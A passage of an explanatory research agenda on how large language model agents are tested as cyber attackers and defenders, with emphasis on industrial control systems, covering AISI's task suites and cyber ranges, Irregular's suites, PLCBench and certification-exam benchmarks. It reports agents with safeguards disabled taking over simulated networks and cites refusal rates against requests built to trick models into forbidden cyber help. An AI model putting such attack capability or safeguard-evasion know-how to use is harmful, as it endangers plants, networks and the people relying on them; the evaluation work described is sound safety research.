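# Evaluating large language models for attack and defence in industrial and cyber settings: a research agenda

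## What is being measured, and how do industrial systems differ from office networks?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write text, including computer code. A model that can write and run code can help people break into a computer network or defend it. Since 2023, government institutes, AI developers and security companies have built tests of both abilities. Most use ordinary office networks or small parts of them. Fewer involve the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines, where an intrusion can stop a machine or injure someone.

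Developers use the scores to decide what protections a new model needs before release, and security agencies use them to warn the organisations they advise. But the meaning of a score depends heavily on how the test was set up, and a result from an office network may not carry over to a waterworks.

### The model and the program around it

On its own, a model only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*. In *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on real industrial controllers, the model picks one action each turn, such as a command to run. The scaffold checks the action, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit.

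One common limit is the *token budget*, which caps how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write during one attempt. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared seven models at different budgets. Each doubling of the computation a model could use during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

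A model's score also depends on its scaffold. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, by almost 40% over the best models in a minimal scaffold. *Elicitation* is testers' term for drawing out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Frenos, a security company that tested how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems, used a fairly simple scaffold. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas conceded that a better scaffold might have raised the scores.

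A published score reflects the model, scaffold and budget together. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because the model might have succeeded with more tokens or a better scaffold.

### A pump, a tank and a controller

Office computers are *information technology* (IT), which handles data. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts building ventilation, door locks with card readers and railway control as OT in its 2023 guide to securing such systems. An *industrial control system* (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, including the controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks.

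For example, a pump might fill a tank of drinking water while a sensor measures the water level. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, compares the measurement with the level the operators want and sends the pump's motor a command to run or stop. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle of a control loop like this takes anything from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. An operator can watch the level on a screen and change the target, but nobody approves each command.

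Attacks on this loop are harder to score than attacks on an office network because part of the loop is physical. If an intruder copies a customer database, the copying is the harm, and a tester can check for it immediately. But a PLC may accept a command with little effect on the water. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the command may concern a value that does not affect the process, the control logic may overwrite that value, or the effect may be too weak to last. It is also not obvious from the network which value does what, because the same pump command can be a named item on one make of PLC and a numbered memory location on another.

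Attackers can therefore reach the equipment without knowing what to do with it, as real intruders often have. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at a food plant who locked out the operators by changing the central controller's credentials, which took no understanding of the machinery. The article quotes researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who call many modern attempts on industrial automation "timid, lazy, or clumsy". If attackers have been held back because they do not understand the process, a model that supplies the missing knowledge could make more difference in a plant than in an office. This is a conjecture, but it is one of the better reasons to test industrial knowledge separately.

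### When a failed attack still does damage

Priorities also differ. On an office network, the confidentiality and integrity of data come first, and a short outage is mostly a nuisance. In a plant, human safety comes first and protection of the process second, and NIST warns that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable. Operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and they may be unable to restart a malfunctioning machine, which is the standard remedy in an office.

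Industrial equipment also stays in service longer than office equipment. NIST puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT. Some run operating systems that the manufacturers no longer patch, and many lack encryption or password protection and the spare computing power to add either. Both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, so updates are infrequent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists outdated software among the weaknesses attackers exploit, along with weak login checks, insecure industrial protocols and poor separation between the office network and the plant.

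Industrial operators have reason to be cautious about software updates, which have caused damage and shutdowns in the past. At NASA, a security patch and the restart it required shut down the controls of a large engineering oven, causing a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart also interfered with the alarm, so nobody noticed the fire for three and a half hours. In 2008, an update to a single computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours.

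Even a routine scan can disrupt industrial equipment. NIST records two accidents caused by ping sweeps, in which one computer sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. One sweep caused an idle nine-foot robotic arm to swing through 180 degrees. Engineers ran another to list the equipment on a chip factory's network, and it froze the production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In a third case, consultants hired to test the security of a gas utility's office network strayed into a part that connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

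None of these people meant any harm, but an attacker's failed attempt could have a similar result, since, as Sabin notes, industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. Most tests of attacking agents report how often the agent reaches its goal and count every other run simply as a failure. In a plant, an agent that makes mistakes and never reaches its goal might still halt production. The success rate leaves out this harm, and the omission may well be worst for weaker models, which make more mistakes.

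Defensive agents raise the same difficulty. Scanning for intruders and restarting suspicious machines is ordinary practice in an office, but no plant manager would allow it. A test that counts only the intruders caught can still give a perfect score to an agent that does this.

### Five claims that a test may support

People cite test results to support different claims about a model. It helps to sort these claims into five types, each with its own kind of evidence.

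1. The model knows facts. Testers use sets of questions, or ask for a plan on paper, as Frenos did.
2. The model performs a single skill. The usual instrument is the *capture-the-flag task*, a self-contained security exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text.
3. The model completes a whole attack or defence. This takes a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which the whole sequence can play out. For industrial equipment it may take a *hardware-in-the-loop test*, in which real control equipment runs a simulated physical process.
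4. The model improves what people achieve. The name for this is *uplift*: the improvement in a person's or team's results that comes from access to a model, compared with their other resources. Measuring it requires human participants, some with the model and some without.
5. The model changes harm in the world. Here the evidence has to come from incidents, losses and outages.

Evidence that an agent has a single attack skill does not establish that it can cause a physical effect or carry out a whole attack, as PLCBench illustrates. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes and, in 240 attempts, had agents built on five models try to push a process into a harmful state and hold it there. In 98 attempts, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. In 137, it got the PLC to accept a command relevant to the process, but it sustained the harmful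 state for the required time in only 75 of those. Counting accepted commands as successes would give a rate of 57%, compared with 31% for sustained physical effect. Even the 31% does not measure a whole attack from the outside, because every run began with the agent already able to reach the controller over the network.

Failures can mislead in the same way. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model could not finish Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial target. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking OT.

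A single report often gives figures for different claims, and these are not always in the same units. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges and had an average success rate of 59% on scenarios that require a full attack. Some of this gap surely reflects the difficulty of combining skills, but the two figures are also scored differently. A narrow challenge counted as solved if the model solved it at least once, while the scenario figure is an average over attempts.

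The link between how much a model helps people and how much it changes the amount of harm is the hardest to establish, whichever one is measured. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency found no new weaknesses under attack, and no capability in the tools that typical attackers had previously lacked. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. A trial that tested only whether a model enabled people to do harder things might therefore have found no effect, even if harm had risen. A count of AI-assisted attacks, however, does not show how many would have happened without AI.

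### Capability and deployed risk

All five claims also require a distinction between a model's *capability* and the risk it poses once deployed. *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit harmful use of a publicly available model. Testers who want to measure capability commonly have them switched off. In a blog post that CyberScoop quoted, AISI wrote that disabling the developers' filters was standard in its cyber testing, and that such conditions do not reflect how the public gets access to these models. Testing this way is sensible because safeguards may fail or somebody may steal the model. But the results measure capability, and the risk from a deployed model also depends on who can use it and how much harmful use the safeguards prevent.

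The two can differ greatly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The company released it broadly the same day, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company applies a stricter limit to accounts it assesses as higher-risk.

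How much protection a 91.5% refusal rate provides depends on how many forbidden answers an attack requires. Suppose each request independently has an 8.5% chance of getting through. Someone who needs one answer and asks five times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36%. Someone who needs five answers and asks for each once succeeds with probability 0.085⁵, or about four in a million. Real requests are not independent, and a provider may notice the pattern, but the published figure still does not establish whether the protection is weak or strong.

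Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it, so the developer can't check who is using it or ensure that its filters stay in place. Measuring what such a model can do without safeguards therefore comes much closer to measuring the risk it poses. AISI's trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that estimate holds, testing a closed model without its safeguards also gives some warning of what will be freely available within a year.

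### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI began this work in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, at which the models improved quickly. It tracked the *time horizon*, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, this rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started building its own ranges because the public exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to evade. The new ranges included a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network attack. That range had no *active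 defender*, a person or system that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way. AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, a condition known as *saturation*, and responded with a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs.

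## How are models tested as attackers on ordinary computer networks?

The simplest tests of attacking skill are capture-the-flag tasks. A program can mark them by checking only the text that the agent submits. Most tasks require one main skill, such as breaking cryptography, attacking a web application or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

Early tests took their tasks from human competitions. Cybench, a popular example, has 40 problems from four professional-level contests, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. Cybench is therefore saturated and mostly of historical interest.

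### AISI's capture-the-flag tasks

AISI built its own larger suite, which had 96 tasks by July 2026, and graded each task by the human experience it normally requires. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down the 70 tasks that the institute uses for comparisons with older models. Eighteen suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. In recent evaluations, each model gets five attempts at a task, and its score is the average success rate.

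Models improved quickly on these tasks. In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginner tasks, and none could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

At the end of April 2026, AISI published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more attempts than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also scored more than four points lower here than in AISI's report a few weeks earlier,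 so a three-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is better.

By then the easier levels were no longer useful for comparing models. Every leading model had solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tasks. Scores this high can hide real differences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The later version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, programs that use a flaw to gain access, but those benchmarks could show little of that advantage.

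### Measuring difficulty in hours

A success rate of 73% depends on which tasks the testers included. Time horizons are an attempt to express results on a scale that is meaningful outside the test suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute calculates them.

1. AISI assigns each task a completion time. For over a third of the tasks it timed human experts, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates.
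2. It runs each model on the tasks with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates it estimates the model's horizon at 80% reliability.
4. It takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons, which gives a doubling time.

The third step requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit that developed the method for software tasks, uses a logistic curve. In one common form, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success drops. Setting this equal to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h divided by the b-th root of 4, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and half of it if b is 2.

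The success threshold therefore matters when comparing published figures. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time, within the token limit, at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. With b equal to 1, the same model would have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. The estimate also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

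### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds, and it used that figure in its trends report that December. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering.

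Other groups have found similar rates using different tasks. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks that took experts between half a second and 25 hours. He found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involving ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For software tasks, METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The similar rates for hacking and software fit AISI's view, as reported by The Decoder, that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming.

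The studies agree much less on the horizons themselves than on their growth rates. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes at 50% success for the best models of July 2025, while AISI's mid-2025 estimate at the same threshold was over an hour. Lyptus estimated about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in early 2026. That is thirty times Peters' figure from well under a year earlier, but most of the difference probably comes from the change of tasks and methods.

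Two groups can find the same growth rate but different levels if one group's experts are consistently slower. If they take twice as long on every task, every horizon the group measures will be twice as long, but the doubling time will be the same. The doubling time is unaffected only if the error is similar across the suite. If the expert times are too high for long tasks and about right for short ones, the trend will look steeper than it is. AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks, so its estimates are most vulnerable to error at the long end of the scale, where the newest models are.

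The gap between the horizons implied by AISI's two doubling times grows quickly. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes and doubles every d months will reach 16 × 2^(m/d) minutes after m months. After 14.1 months, it would be 128 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months (three doublings), but about 54 minutes with a doubling time of eight months. These figures are illustrative calculations rather than forecasts, and AISI also says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

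The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each of the earlier models in turn, so it does not depend on any one of them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, little more than half a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

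### Why the suite ran out

AISI had trouble measuring the newest models with its suite because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt within the token limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. If it almost never fails, they can tell that the horizon is long but can't put a good upper bound on it.

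AISI limits tokens partly to keep the suite usable. It says that without the limit, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. AISI accepts that the published horizons therefore understate what the models can do. The estimated growth rate may also be too low, because recent models benefit more than older ones from additional tokens.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to build them and pay experts to work on each for days. AISI has instead put much of its effort into cyber ranges, though in May it had only two, too few to estimate horizons. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute said in December that it had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

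### The Last Ones

An intruder in a company network has to use many skills in sequence, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps. AISI's cyber range *The Last Ones* tests this on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with network access but no login details. It has to explore, find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

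The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, reports that they are grouped into nine milestones so that a run earns credit for partial progress. A standard agent with common security tools can use up to 100 million tokens per run. No model can hold that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of the run as it grows.

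Published results for *The Last Ones* are easy to mix up, because AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name and reported on GPT-5.5 twice. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two completions in ten runs with three in ten for Mythos Preview, a figure from the earlier version. The May report covered a newer checkpoint, from a later stage of the same model's training, which completed the range in six of ten runs. This checkpoint also completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

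| Model | Where the figure comes from | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Decoder, on AISI's April 2026 evaluation | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |

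AISI's May report does not explain why GPT-5.5 gained a completion. With ten runs, a difference of one is well within chance.

Average steps and complete attacks give different impressions of a model. The earlier Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, more than two-thirds of the attack, but finished the attack in only three of its ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average, just over halfway.

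The number of completed attacks can also rise sharply when the agent has improved only modestly. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of getting through each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. It then completes the attack with probability p³². A 30% completion rate requires p to be about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%, so the agent completes twice as many attacks when its failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. This model is too simple to describe an actual run, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but it suggests that a jump from three completions to six may not mean that skill has doubled.

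Open-weight models do worse on the range than on single tasks. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was better at hacking than any other open-weight model AISI had seen. It matched the best closed models released four months before it on the capture-the-flag tasks, but on *The Last Ones* it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, fell short of Sonnet 4.5. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

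GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lacked the security skill that the next step required, or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI says that the record of completed steps cannot show which. The cause matters for forecasting how these models will improve, because a better scaffold might fix a planning problem but would help less with missing knowledge.

The open models were ahead on price. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts could help a lot if V4-Pro's failures are mostly due to chance, but would help little if it always gets stuck at the same place.

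*The Last Ones* is an easy target in several respects. It has planted weaknesses, no active defenders and few defensive tools, and an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI did not extend this claim to well-defended networks.

### Zero Energy

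AISI built its next major range to test that harder case. The aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way through a company network that has been through a security review and has no planted route (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Because no route has been planted, neither the testers nor the model can be sure that one exists.

The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate domains (groups of machines and accounts under common administration) for the company's corporate, management and research systems. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal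 traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for and blocks malicious activity.

An agent started on its own machine with network access but no account on any of the domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. Recovering a protected credential of the domain's main administrator counted as proof of success. AISI told the agent only the objective.

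GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Success rates on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between two generations of one company's models, a much larger rise than on *The Last Ones*, where they had risen from two or three runs in ten to six.

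Both Astra models scored 100%, so only speed and cost distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was almost three times as fast, at about 40% of the cost. The headlines reported its quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but as Thesis9 points out, building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would need skilled human attackers working on the same network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than *The Last Ones* but cannot say precisely how much harder.

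How the models worked may matter more than their speed. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It could help the result carry over to other networks, because an agent that can investigate an unfamiliar system has some chance almost anywhere, even where defenders have blocked every known technique. AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical"; OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

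### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as it usually does in its cyber tests. According to Constantin, the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released.

A large gap in the test is that endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team read the alerts and no human or AI system responded to them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent team some time to notice an intruder experimenting on its servers. It is unknown whether the model could have worked more quietly, or how much that would have slowed it down. Zero Energy did not test whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access once discovered or do damage.

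The network also lacked some protections that its design called for or that real companies have. AISI turned off a set of Windows features that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, including credentials, because they did not work well on a range built from virtual machines. This may have helped the models, since their goal was to capture a credential. The software also had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

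Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. AISI notes that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result, because a larger network gives an intruder more to search through but also more mistakes to exploit.

The most important limitation in interpreting the results is that the testers misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. The models still had no login details, but AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence that they could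 have got in from outside.

Real networks also contain mistakes like this, and intruders exploit them. But all 23 successful runs were on one range with the same set of mistakes, so they do not show how often the models would succeed across many companies, each with its own errors. In the next version, AISI plans to separate attacks that begin outside the network from those that begin with a foothold inside it.

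Some of the limits make the models look weaker than they are. The agents had no internet access. AISI describes the results as a lower bound and expects that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the work could improve them.

### Irregular's three suites

AISI's ranges test models on a realistic sequence of steps, but there are few ranges and they run on simulated networks. Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on three broader test suites, which also give a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

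| Suite | What the model attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 attacks with many stages | 27% average success | 59% average success |
| Atomic Challenges: network attack | Narrow tasks | 94% average success | 100% average success |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | Narrow tasks | 85% average success | 100% average success |
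| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Narrow tasks | 51% average success | 52% average success |

FrontierCyber is the test least like a capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular gives the model a current, off-the-shelf product and an objective that a tester can verify, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Some challenges involve a known flaw in a realistic configuration, while others require the model to find a new one. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Such discoveries are unusually strong evidence, because the model cannot have learned the answer from its training data if nobody had published it. However, one exploit, for a flaw in a browser component, would not have compromised an ordinary browser by itself, because Irregular had disabled the sandbox, a barrier that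 contains such attacks.

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, the reverse of what the labels suggest. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Only the top category, Elite, matched its prediction, with neither model solving any of its challenges. Time horizons also rely on the assumption that tasks which are harder for people are harder for models, but here human judgements of difficulty hardly tracked the models' success. An overall score of 38% therefore depends heavily on the mix of challenges and cannot easily be converted to a level of human skill.

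CyScenarioBench tests roughly the same skills as AISI's ranges. The model has to plan a whole operation, adapt to what it finds and recover from failures. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Ten scenarios are more informative than one network because a model that does well on all of them is less likely to have succeeded by luckily finding a single weakness.

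Irregular and AISI may well mean different things by a "hardened" target. Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI reported that Astra had taken over a hardened network. In a FrontierCyber challenge, the model attacks a particular product, and if that product is secure, there is nothing else to attack. In a network like Zero Energy, which also had some protections switched off, an intruder can look for the weakest of many systems or for a mistake in how they connect. On this reading, "hardened" is too loose a word to support a comparison between the two results, and evaluators would do better to list the defences that were running.

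The Atomic Challenges are close to saturation in two of their three areas, but they can show which skill limits a model. Astra had a perfect average in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, so the two of the 22 challenges it failed on every attempt must have been in evasion, or avoiding detection. Evasion was also the only area where it showed practically no improvement over Sol.

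The whole suite has 22 challenges, so the evasion scores must rest on only a few tasks, and a larger set might give a different result. Still, they measure a skill that AISI's ranges have not yet tested, because nobody was monitoring those networks for intruders. If Astra is no better than its predecessor at staying hidden, its advantage over Sol could be smaller on a network with an alert security team than the Zero Energy results suggest. AISI has said that it is adding active defences to its ranges.

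## Do models know enough about industrial systems to plan an attack or a defence?

Researchers can test, without using a real plant, whether models have the industrial knowledge that real intruders often lack. They give models exam questions, configuration files and recordings of network traffic, or describe a target and ask for a plan. These tests are cheap and safe, but it is less clear how well they predict results on real equipment.

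### Exam questions

SECURE, an early benchmark, has six sets of security tasks with an emphasis on industrial control systems. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), its creators tested seven models, including GPT-4, and found large gaps in performance.

A more recent benchmark, *CyberCertBench*, is based on the exams that security professionals take. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected multiple-choice questions from exam-preparation websites, removed duplicates and questions with images, and checked the answers by hand. They gave each model five worked examples before a question and counted its answer as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one.

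| Exam | What it covers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco CCNx | General networking and security | 200 | Top models reached 80% or more |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | General concepts of OT security | 43 | Many top models reached 80% or more |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Terms and methods of a series of standards for securing industrial automation | 53 | One model passed 80%, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | Setting up and managing one company's security products | 141 | The best score was 62.4% |

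Keppler and colleagues set their "human expert baseline" at 80%, which they give as the typical pass mark for certificates such as Cisco's, without having people take the exams for comparison. A model that reaches 80% has done about as well as someone who just passed, and an expert would presumably do better.

Models did not consistently score lower on industrial knowledge than on office IT knowledge. Many leading models passed the general OT exam, while the lowest scores were on Fortinet NSE, which mainly covers ordinary IT security products. Models seem to lack detailed knowledge of particular products and formal standards in both IT and industrial settings.

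The industrial exams are also short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81% on ISA/IEC 62443 is 43 correct answers out of 53, and with one fewer it would have scored 79% and failed. If the questions are a random sample of what the exam could contain, the standard error of a score near 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 53), or about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this exam, possibly by chance.

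On the hardest third of the ISA/IEC 62443 questions, larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Keppler and colleagues think the likely cause is training data, which contain a lot of general IT material but few formal standards and little proprietary documentation. The exams test only what a model can recall. If this explanation is right, giving a model the relevant standard or manual could help a lot, and an engineer at work could often do that.

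Two features of the questions could distort the scores. People tend to share exam questions they found difficult or surprising, so the collection may be harder than a real exam. The questions were also on public websites, so some models may have seen them in training, which could raise their scores. The results are also old for this field, since the newest models compared, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025.

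ISA/IEC 62443 describes how to secure a plant, so a model's poor score on the standard does little to hinder attackers and matters mostly to defenders who ask the model for advice.

### Reading and operating a digital substation

An electricity substation connects power lines, often at different voltages. Transformers raise or lower the voltage, and circuit breakers disconnect a line when a fault occurs. A protective relay compares measurements such as current with set limits, and signals the breaker to open if a measurement exceeds its limit. Many of these signals travel along separate copper wires in older substations, but digital substations send them as messages over a network. The IEC 61850 standard defines the messages, which include streams of measurements, fast alerts between devices, and slower exchanges for reading values and sending commands. It also defines the files that describe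 the equipment.

A mistake in these messages or settings can cut off power or leave a transformer unprotected, so substations are a sensible place to test industrial knowledge. But good results on substations are little evidence of what a model knows about refineries or waterworks.

Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CritBench*, wrote 81 tasks for agents in three groups:

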